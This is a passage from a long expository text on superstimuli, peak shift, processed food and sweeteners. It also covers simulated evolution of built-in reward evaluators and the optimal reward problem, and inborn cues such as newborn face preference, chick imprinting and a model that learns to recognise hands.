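Real preferences do not keep rising as a feature is exaggerated, either. Ross-Smith tried her red rod in seven thicknesses from 1 to 12 mm. The pecking rate rose from 13.3 to 18.6 pecks per 30 seconds as the rod thickened from 1 to 3 mm, stayed about the same at 4.5 mm, and fell to 15.7 at 12 mm. Some other preferences are for features the species lacks. Female least auklets, small seabirds whose males have no crest, prefer males to which researchers have attached one. Related auklets do have crests, so the preference may be older than the species.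 A score that keeps rising explains the preference for giant eggs well, but it cannot be the whole explanation for superstimuli.

### Peak shift in pigeons

An animal can also learn to prefer a stimulus more extreme than the one that brought it food. In 1959 Harley Hanson gave pigeons food for pecking at a disc lit by greenish-yellow light with a wavelength of 550 nanometres (nm). For some of the birds, he alternated this light with one of a slightly longer wavelength, which never brought food. He then showed all the birds a range of colours. Pigeons trained only with the 550 nm light pecked most at about that wavelength, while those that had gone unrewarded at 555 or 560 nm pecked most at about 540 nm.

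Psychologists call this *peak shift*. Kenneth Spence had predicted it in 1937, on the assumption that a reward makes an animal more inclined to respond to similar stimuli, while a failure makes it less inclined to respond to stimuli similar to that one. If both effects follow a bell curve, the inclination to peck at wavelength *x* is one curve minus the other:

exp(−(*x* − 550)² / 2σ²) − 0.8 exp(−(*x* − 560)² / 2σ²)

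The width σ sets how far each effect spreads, and the 0.8 makes failure count slightly less than success. With σ at 15 nm, the sums are as follows.

| Wavelength (nm) | Effect of reward | Effect of failure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 530 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| 540 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| 550 (rewarded) | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 560 (unrewarded) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 570 | 0.41 | 0.64 | −0.23 |

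The peak is near 542 nm, because a small move away from the rewarded colour only slightly weakens the response learned from reward, while increasing the distance from the unrewarded colour. If we move the unrewarded colour to 590 nm, the peak shifts by less than 1 nm. Hanson also found smaller shifts when the two colours were further apart.

Spence's calculation gets the height of the peak wrong. Subtracting one curve from another can only lower the result, so it predicts that pigeons will peck less at their new preferred wavelength than birds without discrimination training do at 550 nm, but Hanson's pigeons pecked much more. Something besides subtraction must have raised their rate, perhaps the contrast between periods with food and periods without.

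Stefano Ghirlanda and Enquist argued in a 2003 review, *A Century of Generalization*, that peak shift and inborn superstimuli are the same phenomenon. In both, an animal has to separate things worth responding to from things that are not, and it extends the difference to new cases. They found that responses to colours or tones usually peak and then fall, whereas responses to brightness or loudness tend to keep rising with intensity. That would explain why birds respond so strongly to giant eggs, while Hanson's pigeons did not prefer blue.

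Other researchers place the two on a scale, with fixed inborn biases at one end and biases that depend wholly on experience at the other. The difference matters for correcting the error. A pigeon that gets no food for pecking at 540 nm will eventually stop, but an inborn detector will not change however often the animal goes unrewarded. The animal can at best learn to act differently despite the detector's score.

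### Processed food

People eat more than they need when most of their food is ultra-processed, or made mainly from refined ingredients and additives. In *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*, Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019) had 20 adults live in a hospital research unit for four weeks, eating ultra-processed food for two weeks and unprocessed food for two weeks, in random order. The researchers offered about twice the calories each person needed, matched the two diets for sugar, fat, fibre and salt, and told people to eat as much or as little as they liked. People ate 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet and gained 0.9 kg, while on the unprocessed diet they lost 0.9 kg.

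The participants did not find the ultra-processed meals significantly more pleasant, so the food may not have scored unusually high for taste, even though the result looks like the effect of a superstimulus. They ate these meals faster, and the solid food contained about 85% more calories per gram, so they may have taken in the extra calories before their bodies' signals of fullness could stop the meal. According to the paper's calculations, up to half of the extra intake might also come from people eating until they had enough protein, since the ultra-processed diet contained slightly less of it.

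Later trials fit this explanation reasonably well. In a 2024 experiment in Japan, nine overweight men ate about 800 more calories a day during a week on ultra-processed food, and chewed less for each calorie. In a 2025 British trial, 55 adults spent eight weeks on each of two diets that followed official healthy-eating advice. They lost about 2% of their weight on minimally processed food and about 1% on ultra-processed food, so people on an ultra-processed diet don't always gain weight.

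### Sweeteners

A calorie-free sweetener is a purer case because it activates the sweetness detector and supplies almost nothing else. If the sweetness signal were all that mattered, people would drink diet cola and go hungry. Replacing sugar with sweetener would have no effect on weight if the body compensated exactly for the missing calories.

In a Dutch trial published in 2012, 641 children drank one small can a day of either a sugary drink or an identical-tasting one with sweetener, without knowing which. After 18 months, the children on sweetener had gained about 1 kg less than those on sugar, so they had not fully replaced the missing calories. A 2022 World Health Organization review pooled many trials and found that people given sweeteners weighed about 0.7 kg less than people who were not. The difference appeared mainly in trials where the sweetener replaced sugar. Yet in studies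 that followed people for years without assigning them a diet, those who consumed more sweetener were more likely to become obese. People who are already gaining weight may switch to diet drinks, which would produce that pattern even if sweeteners were harmless.

Sweeteners may also damage the learned connection between sweetness and calories. In 2008 Susan Swithers and Terry Davidson reported that rats gained more weight on yoghurt with saccharin than on yoghurt with sugar, and argued that sweetness had stopped being a useful signal of energy for the rats given saccharin. Another laboratory later found more weight gain on the sugared yoghurt. In people, a 2025 experiment with 75 adults found that a drink with sucralose left them hungrier than a sugary drink, but no hungrier than water. That suggests that sucralose tastes sweet but does little to satisfy the body's other checks.

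### Drugs that bypass the senses

The beetle's bottle and the sweetener both work through a sense organ, but cocaine acts directly on the brain. It slows the removal of dopamine from the gaps between brain cells, so dopamine builds up regardless of what the eyes, tongue or gut have detected. It resembles the wire to the detector in the example of the hundred foods, and better senses would not prevent this.

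In 2004, the computational neuroscientist David Redish worked out how this might affect a learner that follows the temporal-difference rule. The chimpanzee's token could never be worth more than 1, because the prediction error shrank as the animal came to expect the grape. If a drug produces the signal for "better than expected", the error never falls to zero. Suppose the step size is 0.5, as it was for the chimpanzee, and the error cannot fall below 0.5. Each dose then raises the drug's value by at least 0.25, so after twenty doses the value is at least 5 and still rising.

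Rats learn little about a second cue for sugar that they already expect. In Redish's model, cocaine always comes as a surprise, so rats should learn about a second cue for it even when they already expect the drug. But in a 2007 experiment, they learned little about the second cue, just as with food. Value that grows without limit is therefore probably too simple an explanation of addiction, although cocaine certainly raises dopamine directly.

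A reward that acts directly on the brain is not necessarily more attractive than one that comes through the senses. Magalie Lenoir and colleagues let rats choose between intravenous cocaine and water sweetened with saccharin, and 94% preferred the saccharin. Rats rarely encountered anything that sweet as they evolved, so the calorie-free drink may have been a superstimulus strong enough to beat the drug.

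### Knowing better

Someone who reads "zero calories" on a can knows that the drink has no food value, but it still tastes good. This knowledge is in the person's world model, and the sweetness circuit, which receives signals from the tongue, has no access to it. Similarly, a dieter can correctly judge a cake to be unhealthy and still want it.

In a 2009 experiment, Todd Hare, Colin Camerer and Antonio Rangel had 37 dieters rate foods for taste and health, then scanned their brains while they chose what to eat. About half of the dieters usually turned down food that they rated as tasty but unhealthy. The others mostly chose by taste, though their own ratings showed that they knew which foods were bad for them. In the first group, a brain region that tracks the value of options responded to both health and taste. In the second group, it responded only to taste, so what these dieters knew about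 health didn't affect how much they valued the food.

A belief about food can sometimes alter a fairly old bodily signal, at least for a while. In a 2011 study, Alia Crum and colleagues gave 46 people the same 380-calorie milkshake twice, labelled once as an indulgent 620-calorie treat and once as a sensible 140-calorie drink. Levels of ghrelin, a hormone that promotes hunger, fell more steeply after the "indulgent" one. But the effect followed what people believed, even though the labels were false, so it gives no protection against a misleading label.

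### Limits on superstimuli in nature

Most animals do not starve beside a superstimulus, partly because the score for a thing usually falls as the animal gets more of it. Ten Cate's chicks pecked less at the red patch when they saw it too often, and Ross-Smith's pecked less at the third model in a session than at the first. People also tire of the taste of what they are eating sooner than they tire of other foods. Barbara Rolls and colleagues found in 1981 that people ate about a third more when given sandwiches with four different fillings than when every sandwich had the same filling. Variety therefore weakens this defence, and modern supermarkets offer a lot of variety.

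Fullness is a second brake on eating, but something has to trigger it. In Hall's experiment, people on the ultra-processed diet ate about 25 fewer calories each day than the day before, but in the second week they still ate 459 more a day than on unprocessed food. Strengthening the fullness signal can help. In a 2021 trial, semaglutide, a drug that imitates a gut hormone released after meals, led to an average weight loss of about 15% over 68 weeks, compared with 2% for a placebo. The male beetle had no similar brake, presumably because a bottle never provides whatever normally ends a mating.

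Experience can make an animal more selective. Tinbergen describes a male cichlid that grew up alone and would court a silvery ball, while males that had lived with other fish courted no model, however accurate. As they grew, the young gulls that Ross-Smith took from their nests responded less to flat card heads and more to real heads. Age without experience does not have this effect. Among chicks that had never met a parent, the older ones pecked the red rod more than the younger ones, probably because their coordination had improved.

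An animal also has to use up resources to exaggerate a signal. The red in a gull's bill comes from pigments that the bird must get from food, and healthier birds tend to have larger or brighter spots. *Families on the spot* (2009) reports that when researchers enlarged the spot on one member of a pair of yellow-legged gulls, its partner put twice as much effort into feeding the young. A person can paint on a larger spot without the food or health that a gull would normally need to grow one. Superstimuli from human industry are hard to resist partly because manufacturers don't face the limits that kept the original signal roughly reliable.

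A cuckoo lays its egg in another bird's nest, and the chick pushes out the host's own eggs or young. The chick's rapid calls sound like a whole brood of hungry chicks, which helps get the hosts to bring enough food. Its bright red mouth, however, does not seem to be a superstimulus for at least three of its common hosts. Hosts have had time to evolve defenses, and many throw out eggs that look wrong. In studies of great reed warblers in Japan, Arnon Lotem and colleagues found that younger breeders accepted cuckoo eggs more often than older breeders did, apparently because the birds have to learn what their own eggs look like.

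That lesson works because a cuckoo's egg usually lies among several of the host's own. Lotem pointed out in 1993 that learning to recognise chicks the same way would be disastrous, because a cuckoo chick is alone in the nest by the time it is big enough to recognise. A warbler that raised a cuckoo in its first brood would learn that its chicks look like cuckoos, and would reject its own young in every later year. Warblers do better on average by feeding whatever hatches, which is why a bird that can spot a foreign egg will still feed a cuckoo chick several times its own size.

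## 1991 to 2010: simulated evolution of built-in evaluators

A warbler that feeds a cuckoo chick may leave no young of its own that season, but its reward system does not respond to the loss. Natural selection works on how many descendants an animal leaves, yet animals find things like sweetness and warmth rewarding. One reason is that an animal could learn very little from a reward for reproducing. The reward would come at most a few times in a life, long after most of the actions that led to it, and an animal that starved in its first week would never get it.

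In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987), Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan worked out how much a species gains if its members can recognise success early enough to benefit from it. They imagined an organism that does well only if 20 connections in its brain are all correct. Random genes have about one chance in a million (1 in 2²⁰) of getting them all right, and 19 correct connections are no better than ten, so selection can't improve the organism gradually. Hinton and Nowlan then let the genes leave some connections open, for the organism to set by trial and error. An organism born with ten correct connections and ten open ones has only 1,024 combinations to try, and 1,000 random tries give it a 62% chance of finding the right one. They concluded that one learning trial can help evolution almost as much as producing a new organism.

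Hinton and Nowlan gave these organisms the ability to tell when they had found the right combination, but a real species would have to evolve that ability.

### Two inherited networks

The computer scientists David Ackley and Michael Littman used simulated evolution to produce built-in evaluators in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (1991). Their agents moved around a grid that contained plants to eat and carnivores to avoid. According to *Chapter 3*, a set of lecture notes on genetic algorithms, an agent that had stored enough energy cloned itself with mutations or mated with a neighbour. An agent died if it ran out of energy or a carnivore killed it. Ackley and Littman did not score the agents' behaviour, so selection depended only on survival and reproduction.

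Every agent inherited two neural networks. The evaluation network took in what the agent could sense and produced one number rating the situation. Its connections stayed fixed for life. The action network chose the agent's moves, and the agent's genes set only the starting connections of this network. After each move, the agent compared the new situation's score with the old one's. A rise made the agent more likely to repeat that move in similar situations, and a fall made it less likely.

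An agent whose evaluation network gave nearby plants a high score therefore learned to walk towards plants, while one whose network gave carnivores a high score learned to walk towards carnivores. The second agent could not learn from experience that this was a mistake, because its score only rose as a carnivore came closer. The mistake ended when the carnivore killed the agent and its genes disappeared.

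Ackley and Littman measured how long populations took to die out. Populations that could both evolve and learn lasted longest, followed by those that could only learn. Those that could only evolve died out much sooner. Ackley and Littman suggested that random genes are more likely to produce a good evaluator than good behaviour. An evaluator only has to score a near plant above a distant one, whereas an action network needs a different move for a plant in each direction.

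They then looked at which genes changed over time in a population that survived for a very long time. Genes with no function accumulated mutations freely and served as a baseline. Early on, the evaluation network's genes for scoring plants changed much less than the baseline, presumably because agents with damaged copies learned the wrong things and died. Later, agents were born with a tendency to approach plants. The genes behind that tendency became stable, and the genes for scoring plants began to drift.

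This is a case of the *Baldwin effect*, in which learning changes the course of evolution. *Development and the Baldwin Effect* (Downing, 2004) divides it into two phases. At first, learning keeps alive individuals whose inborn behaviour is nearly good enough. Later, chance mutations make the learned behaviour inborn, and individuals born with it have the advantage because they don't need time or resources to learn it.

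An evaluator can therefore decay while behaviour stays good. The decay can't go on indefinitely if agents keep learning, because an evaluator that scored plants badly would gradually train an agent out of its inborn habit. But an agent that dies young might never lose the habit, and the fault would show only if agents began to live longer or had to learn something new about plants.

A hand-chosen evaluator can make learning work against evolution. *Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure* (Griffioen, Smit and Eiben, 2008) simulated agents that could decide whether to mate. Energy is a reasonable proxy for survival but not for reproduction, and agents rewarded according to their energy lost interest in mating. Adding a separate reward that always made mating pleasant solved the problem.

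### The optimal reward problem

Ackley and Littman showed that an evaluator can evolve, but not what a good one looks like. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, defined the best reward function as the one whose learner achieves the most fitness over its life:

r* = arg max (over r in R) of E[ F(h) ], with h ∼ ⟨A(r), W⟩ and W ∼ P

Here *A* is a particular learner, with its own memory and learning speed, and *r* is one candidate from the set *R* of reward functions it could have. *W* is a world drawn at random from the range *P* of worlds it might be born into. The history *h* is everything that happens during the learner's life in that world as it learns from *r*, and F(h) is its resulting fitness. E is the average over many such lives. A brute-force search tries each reward function in many simulated lives and keeps the one with the highest average fitness, regardless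 of how much reward the learner collects.

The search includes fitness itself as a candidate reward function, so the best reward function can never do worse than fitness. Experiments are needed to find out whether any other candidate does better.

Singh and his co-workers put food in one corner of a small grid and water in another. Fitness depended only on eating, but a thirsty agent could not eat. They tested 3,240 reward functions on agents that lived for 75,000 steps. Many beat the best function based on fitness alone, and all of those penalised thirst. The best gave −0.05 to an agent that was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 to one that was only hungry, a thirst penalty of 0.04. Only a narrow range of penalties helped. With larger ones, agents drank so often that they ate too little.

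An agent rewarded only for eating could in principle have learned to value water too, as Wolfe's chimpanzees learned to value chips, but a built-in dislike of thirst saves the time that learning would take. Agents needed water in every world, and the inborn reward covered that need, while each agent learned where to find water in its own world.

In another experiment in the same paper, Singh and colleagues put food in boxes but left the boxes empty for the first 10,000 steps of an agent's 20,000-step life, so nothing it did during this childhood could raise its fitness. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent −0.01 for opening a box and −0.05 otherwise. That difference was enough to make agents spend their childhood opening empty boxes, which an observer might well call play, and they were ready when the food arrived. The amount mattered here too. Singh, Lewis and colleagues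 report in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010) that some reward functions made agents open boxes so eagerly that they didn't stop to eat.

Both experiments used tiny worlds, and the researchers searched nearly every option, which natural selection cannot do. A thirst penalty that works only within a narrow range might be hard for evolution to find. But *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (2010) used a search modelled on evolution and also found reward functions that taught agents better than the task's own reward. The two experiments also gave the fitness-based reward an advantage, because their agents could sense every gain in fitness as it happened, which no real animal can do.

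### Worms or fish

The best reward to give an agent can even reverse the designer's order of preference. In *The Optimal Reward Problem*, Sorg (2011) built a grid with an endless supply of worms in the top right corner and fish in the bottom right. An agent could eat worms on the spot, but to eat a fish it had to carry an uneaten worm around some barriers and use it as bait. Each worm was worth 0.04 to the designer and each fish was worth 1. Sorg varied the agents' lifespan from 1,000 to 50,000 steps and searched for the best reward at each length.

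| Lifespan in steps | Best reward for eating a worm | Best reward for eating a fish |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 12,000 | slightly positive | zero |
| 12,000 to 25,000 | strongly positive | strongly negative |
| 26,000 or more | strongly negative | strongly positive |

Agents took about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. Those with shorter lives never learned, so the reward for fish made no difference. With a lifespan of 12,000 to 25,000 steps, an agent could learn to fish but would die before the benefit made up for the effort, and the best reward kept it away from fish. With a longer life, learning to fish was worth the effort, and the best reward punished the agent for eating its bait.

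The designer's goals were the same in all three rows. At every lifespan, agents with these rewards did better than agents rewarded 0.04 for a worm and 1 for a fish. Sorg even added the best constant to all of the second group's rewards, since that changes how much a learner explores. The second group switched to fishing only when its lifespan reached about 40,000 steps, and at longer lifespans it stayed roughly 450 points behind.

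So for a learner with limited time, rewarding a proxy can serve the designer better than rewarding the goal. The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels had made a similar argument about people in 2006. Someone who fully understood the causes and statistics of the world would leave more descendants by aiming for them directly. People who understand less will leave more if they find intermediate things like eating and sex attractive in themselves. As Sorg recounts, they used the same reasoning to explain why people stay afraid of a snake after hearing that it is harmless.

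Littman (2022) and co-workers at Brown University returned to the question of why learners learn faster from some rewards than from others that lead to the same behaviour in the end. They recommend rewards that make the right action clearly better than the alternatives and don't require the learner to look far ahead. A penalty for eating bait meets both conditions, because it comes at the same step as the mistake.

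### When the learner gets better

Besides lacking time, a learner may be unable to plan far ahead. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, simulated a bird in a grid of three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. After the bird ate it, another appeared in a different corridor. The bird could see the worm but plan only a limited number of steps ahead, so a distant worm had no effect on its choices. The researchers added a reward for actions the bird had not taken recently in the same place, which kept it moving through the corridors until a worm came within its planning range. In some cases this helped as much as planning two steps further.

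The benefit disappeared when the bird could not plan at all, because it then moved at random whatever its reward. It also disappeared when the bird could plan eight steps ahead. The bird could then always work out how to reach the worm, and no reward did better than simply rewarding it for worms.

In a second experiment, the bird could plan without limit, but it saw a worm only when standing on it and could not remember which corridors it had just checked. Its world model kept predicting food where it had found food before, so a bird rewarded only for worms got stuck and ate fewer than two on average over 200,000 steps. A bird that moved at random ate about 1,200, one with the added reward for novelty ate about 14,900, and one that remembered where it had looked ate about 23,000. The provisional scores of Ng, Harada and Russell could not have helped the stuck bird. They leave a learner's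 best policy unchanged, and the policy that seemed best under this bird's faulty world model was the one that got it stuck.

A proxy that makes up for a learner's weakness may therefore become useless, or harmful, once the weakness is gone. Sorg and his co-workers chose a new reward for each planning depth, so they did not test what happens when a better learner keeps the old one. We can estimate this from the fish example. Suppose that an agent eating worms gets one every step, and that an agent that has learned to fish catches one fish every 13.5 steps. If learning to fish takes 12,000 steps, the two strategies break even at about 26,000 steps, as they did for Sorg. Now suppose a faster learner needs only 3,000 steps to learn to fish.

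| Lifespan in steps | Points from worms | Slow learner, fishing | Fast learner, fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 400 | 0 | 519 |
| 20,000 | 800 | 593 | 1,259 |
| 30,000 | 1,200 | 1,333 | 2,000 |

With a lifetime of 20,000 steps, the slow learner does best under an evaluator that rewards worms and punishes fish. The same evaluator limits the fast learner to about 800 points, when it could have scored 1,259, because learning faster only makes it avoid fish sooner.

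A change in circumstances can do the same damage. Sorg compared the reward tuned for a lifespan of 25,000 steps with the one tuned for 26,000. Agents with the first reward kept eating worms however long they lived, and fell further behind agents with the second. The best reward also depended on how often agents moved at random, because the more often they did, the more they ate the bait on the way and the longer they had to live before fishing was worthwhile.

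Not every tuned evaluator goes out of date like this. The evaluator for long lives, which punishes worms and rewards fish, would suit the fast learner in every row of the table, because it encourages what a better learner should do anyway. The evaluator for shorter lives works by steering the learner away from the designer's real goal, so it does more harm as the learner becomes more capable of reaching that goal.

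## 1991 to 2017: inborn cues that direct what an infant learns

In simulations by Ackley, Littman and Singh, evaluators shaped learners by scoring them. An inborn circuit can also shape a learner by directing its attention. If such a circuit makes a newborn turn towards faces more often than towards other objects, the baby can learn what a face is from the examples it sees.

A detector that only picks out examples to learn from can make many mistakes without doing much harm. Even if a third of the things a baby turns towards are not faces, the baby can still learn accurately what faces look like, provided that the mistakes don't all look alike. A sweetness detector, by contrast, gives the reward itself, so it will reward a calorie-free jelly for life.

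### Newborns and drawings of faces

In *CONSPEC and CONLERN*, Morton and Johnson (1991) proposed that babies learn about faces through two separate mechanisms. *Conspec* is inborn and makes a newborn turn towards anything with roughly the layout of a face, perhaps just three dark blobs where the eyes and mouth should be. *Conlern* learns what faces look like from whatever the baby looks at. Conspec only has to pick out a parent's face from the other things usually found around a baby, so it doesn't have to tell a human from a monkey.

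The theory addressed a puzzle. *Visual following and pattern discrimination of face-like stimuli by newborn infants* (Goren, Sarty and Wu, 1975) had reported that babies with a median age of nine minutes turned their eyes and heads further to follow a drawn face than a scrambled one. Yet one-month-olds did not look longer at drawn faces than at scrambled ones. If babies gradually learn to prefer faces, the preference should not appear at birth and then vanish.

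Johnson, Morton and their colleagues repeated the experiment with 24 babies who were 37 minutes old on average. Each baby lay in an experimenter's lap while she moved a white, head-shaped card slowly to one side. She had shuffled the cards and could see only their identical backs. The babies' eyes followed a face for 48 degrees on average, a scrambled face for 40 and a blank card for 21, so they preferred the face to the scrambled face only slightly, but preferred either pattern to the blank much more strongly.

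The researchers then gave older babies two tests. In one, they timed how long a baby looked at a picture straight ahead. Five-week-olds showed no preference, while ten-week-olds looked longest at the face. In the other, a motor slowly turned the baby's chair, so the baby had to turn its head to keep the picture in view. The five-week-olds followed the face furthest, while the ten-week-olds showed no preference. A single mechanism that grows stronger or weaker with age could not produce both results. When the researchers split the youngest group by age, only babies under about a month old still followed the face further, which suggests this preference fades between four and six weeks.

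It seems unlikely that the newborns learned about faces in their first half hour. The delivery staff in the 1975 study wore partial masks, and in later tests the preference did not grow with age over the first two days. Some researchers have reported a preference for face-like patterns before birth, though *Free viewing biases for complex scenes in preschoolers and adults* notes that others question their methods.

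### Faces or top-heavy patterns

Newborns see only coarse, high-contrast patterns, and a face might attract them simply because it contains many of these. The psychologist K. A. Kleiner tested this in 1987 on 48 babies about two days old. A picture can be split mathematically into its *amplitude*, which is how much coarse and fine pattern it contains, and its *phase*, which is how those patterns line up. Kleiner combined the amplitude of a drawn face with the phase of a lattice. The resulting picture should be as visible to a newborn as the drawn face, but it does not look like a face. The babies looked at the drawn face 69% of the time.

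Visibility still mattered a great deal. A picture that combined the phase of the face with the amplitude of the lattice attracted the babies no more than the lattice did. Morton and Johnson also found that a checkerboard designed to suit a newborn's eyesight made babies turn much more than a drawn face did. Conspec, if it exists, is only one of several things that direct a newborn's gaze.

Francesca Simion and her colleagues suggested that newborns prefer any outlined shape with more elements in its upper half, such as a face, which has two eyes above one mouth. *Face perception and processing in early infancy* defends this kind of explanation, in which general biases lead babies to faces without a built-in template of a face.

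Johnson, Senju and Tomalski (2014), in *The two-process theory of face processing*, reply by citing an experiment by Teresa Farroni and colleagues, in which newborns preferred an upright face only when its features were darker than the background. A preference for top-heavy shapes should not depend on this contrast, but a face detector might, because eyes and mouths lie in shadow when light comes from above. Johnson and his co-authors accept that, on this evidence, newborns could be responding either to dark blobs where the eyes and mouth would be or to any surface with more dark areas near the top.

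For most babies, it makes little difference whether the inborn cue is a pair of eyes or a top-heavy pattern, because nearly every top-heavy thing with dark patches that they see up close is a face. *Face Processing in Early Development* considers a possible exception, a baby whose carers all wear surgical masks. A detector for eyes should still work, because the eyes are visible. But if the baby takes the top of the mask for the lower edge of the face, the face becomes a forehead with eyes below it, which is no longer top-heavy.

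The detector probably lies outside the cortex. Simion and her colleagues covered one eye of each newborn and found that the newborns preferred faces only on the outer side of the uncovered eye's field of view. That side mainly feeds an older visual pathway through the superior colliculus, at the top of the brainstem. This fits Byrnes's view that the brainstem is mostly fixed.

Newly hatched tortoises also prefer face-like patterns, according to *Face detection mechanisms*. Tortoises don't raise their young, so the preference may be older than parental care, and mammals and birds may have put it to a new use.

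### Chicks that follow a red box

Morton and Johnson based their theory on work on *filial imprinting*, in which a newly hatched chick or duckling learns to recognise and follow its mother. Chicks allow cleaner experiments than babies because researchers can hatch them in the dark and control everything they see.

A chick hatched in the dark prefers a stuffed hen to a jumble of pieces cut from a hen's skin, mainly because of the arrangement of the head and neck. The preference is not very exact, since chicks also approach a stuffed duck and even a stuffed polecat, which is a predator (McCabe, 2026, *Filial Imprinting*). Chicks left undisturbed in the dark don't develop the preference, but a little handling is enough to bring it out.

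Experimenters can make a chick follow the wrong thing by showing it another moving object instead of a hen. According to Johnson and colleagues, almost any conspicuous object works if it moves and is bigger than a matchbox. Experimenters often use a rotating red box with a light inside, sometimes with a recording of a hen's call to make the chick learn faster. Fifteen minutes with the box produces a preference that lasts at least two days. An hour produces a preference that is about as strong but weakens less if the chick later sees a different object.

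This learning can reverse a chick's earlier preference. In one experiment that McCabe describes, researchers gave untrained chicks a choice between the red box and a blue cylinder, then spent two hours showing each chick the object it had liked less. On average, the chicks made 40% of their approaches to that object before the two hours and 73% after.

With longer exposure, chicks learn much finer distinctions. After a little over three hours with one stuffed jungle fowl, they prefer it to another that looks very similar. For a while during imprinting, chicks favour objects slightly different from the familiar one, which may lead them to look at their mother from new angles. They also seem to combine these views. Chicks that saw two views of a model hen in quick alternation were slower to learn to treat the views differently, as if they took both to be the same hen.

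Imprinting usually takes place within a day or two of hatching, according to *Resurgence of an Inborn Attraction for Animate Objects via Thyroid Hormone T3*, though the period can last a few days longer if nothing suitable appears. *Suppressive Modulation of the Chick Forebrain Network for Imprinting by Thyroid Hormone* reports that chicks four to six days old normally can't be imprinted, but that an injection of thyroid hormone makes imprinting possible again within about 30 minutes. The limited period protects a chick from switching to a stranger later. It also gives a chick that has learned the wrong object less chance to correct the mistake, although chicks that live with other chicks after imprinting on a box come to prefer the box less.

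Brain damage can impair a chick's learning without removing its inborn preference. When researchers destroyed a small region of the forebrain called the IMM, chicks could no longer form or keep a preference for a red box, but they still turned towards hen-like objects. The same damage only mildly affected chicks that had imprinted on a stuffed hen, presumably because their inborn preference still drew them to it.

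The chick's forebrain does not seem to check whether an object looks like a hen before learning about it. Johnson and colleagues think the inborn preference works simply by turning the chick towards its mother, so that it learns about her. That is enough in a farmyard or a forest, but in a laboratory the chick forms just as real an attachment to a box. Imprinting differs importantly from a baby's learning to recognise faces because it also determines what the chick wants to be near.

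### From moving objects to hands

A cue can also point to something it does not resemble. *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts* (Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, 2012) describes a computer model of how babies might learn to recognise hands. Hands are hard to learn from pictures alone because they change shape constantly and rarely stand out. But hands often make other things move, and babies notice early when one thing sets another in motion.

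The model learned from videos of people moving about and handling objects. Nobody told it where the hands were.

1. It divided each frame into small squares and looked for a *mover event*. In such an event, a square stays still for two seconds, movement enters and leaves it within a second, and the square then stays still for two more seconds but looks different. A hand taking a cup from a table produces this pattern. A person walking past does not, because the square looks the same afterwards.
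2. It cut out a larger patch around each event and tracked it for two seconds to collect more views. It took 2,500 of these patches as examples of hands, and 2,500 patches from nearby as examples of other things.
3. It trained an ordinary image classifier to tell the two sets apart.
4. It used the classifier's most confident detections as new examples for two classifiers. One learned what hands look like, and the other learned where they lie in relation to the face and arms. If the second found a hand at the end of a familiar arm position, the first could learn a new grip from it. If the first recognised a familiar grip, the second could learn a new arm position.

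After step 3, 97% of the things the model identified as hands were hands, but it found only 2% of all the hands in the videos, mostly ones grasping something. After three rounds of step 4, it did nearly as well as the same classifiers trained on hands that people had labelled.

Ullman and his co-workers also tried other ways of choosing the first 2,500 patches.

| Cue for choosing patches | Patches that showed a hand |
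|---|---|
| Looks like an object of some kind | 0.2% |
| Stands out visually | 0.5% |
| Has features typical of pictures of people | 1.8% |
| Moves | 16.8% |
| Makes something else move | 64.7% |

The first three cues found too few hands to train a useful detector. The researchers compared detectors trained with the last two cues, setting each to find 2% of the hands. The detector trained with mover events was correct in 91% of its detections, and the one trained with movement in general was correct in 27%.

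Mover events were wrong about a third of the time, so the detector was more accurate than the examples it learned from. This is probably because the wrong patches had little in common. About 1,620 of the 2,500 patches showed hands. If the other 880 were spread evenly over 20 kinds of thing, there would be 44 of each, and hands would outnumber any other kind by about 37 to 1. When any movement counted as the cue, only 420 patches showed hands. If the other 2,080 were mostly heads, legs and bodies of people walking past, each of these would outnumber the hands, and the classifier would learn to find people walking. A cue can therefore be wrong quite often and still work, as long as it isn't wrong in the same way every time. A laboratory chick's cue is wrong in the same way every time, because the red box is the only thing the chick sees.

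A baby also sees its own hands. When the researchers trained the model on videos of people's own hands, filmed from their own point of view, only about 15% of its most confident detections of other people's freely moving hands were correct, compared with 97% for the model trained on mover events.

### From hands to eyes

A learner can use the same events to learn where other people are looking, because people usually look at an object as they reach for it. At the start of each mover event, the model found the person's face and stored its image with the direction from the face to the event. To estimate where a new person was looking, it found the ten stored faces most like the new one and averaged their directions, giving more weight to the closest matches.

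Ullman and his co-workers trained this part of the model on videos of seven people and tested it on an eighth, repeating the process for each person. It was nearly as accurate as two adults who judged the same pictures. The model thus started with a detector that only registers one thing moving another and learned to tell where someone is looking, which is much closer to what that person has in mind.

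The model started with a working face detector and the ability to track moving things, and its videos came from a fixed camera. The researchers left open whether babies are born noticing mover events or learn to notice them very early. The model shows that such a cue would be enough, but not that babies use it. Researchers could test the idea by raising monkeys with a machine that moves objects around. Ullman and his co-workers predict that the brain regions that respond to hands might come to respond to the machine, much as a chick comes to follow a box.

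*Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025) applies the same approach to other concepts. It compares pairs of similar networks that learn to predict what will happen in a scene. One network in each pair first learns a simpler concept that babies acquire early, such as whether something is alive or has a goal, and this gives it an advantage over the other.

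These models learn to find hands or follow a gaze, but they don't assign any reward to what they find. For a baby to care about what it has learned to recognise, something must also connect the concept to reward, as a smile might do for faces.

### Monkeys that never saw a face

If babies need an inborn cue to find faces, an animal raised without seeing faces should still have that cue. Two research groups raised monkeys this way and reached opposite conclusions.

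In *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces*, Sugita (2008) kept infant monkeys from seeing any face for six months to two years. When the monkeys first saw photographs, they looked more at faces than at objects, and did not prefer monkey faces to human ones. They could also tell individual faces apart. Sugita then let each monkey see either human or monkey faces for a month. Afterwards, they were good at telling apart faces of the kind they had seen, but had trouble with the other kind. Sugita concluded that monkeys have an inborn but flexible ability to process faces, which experience narrows.

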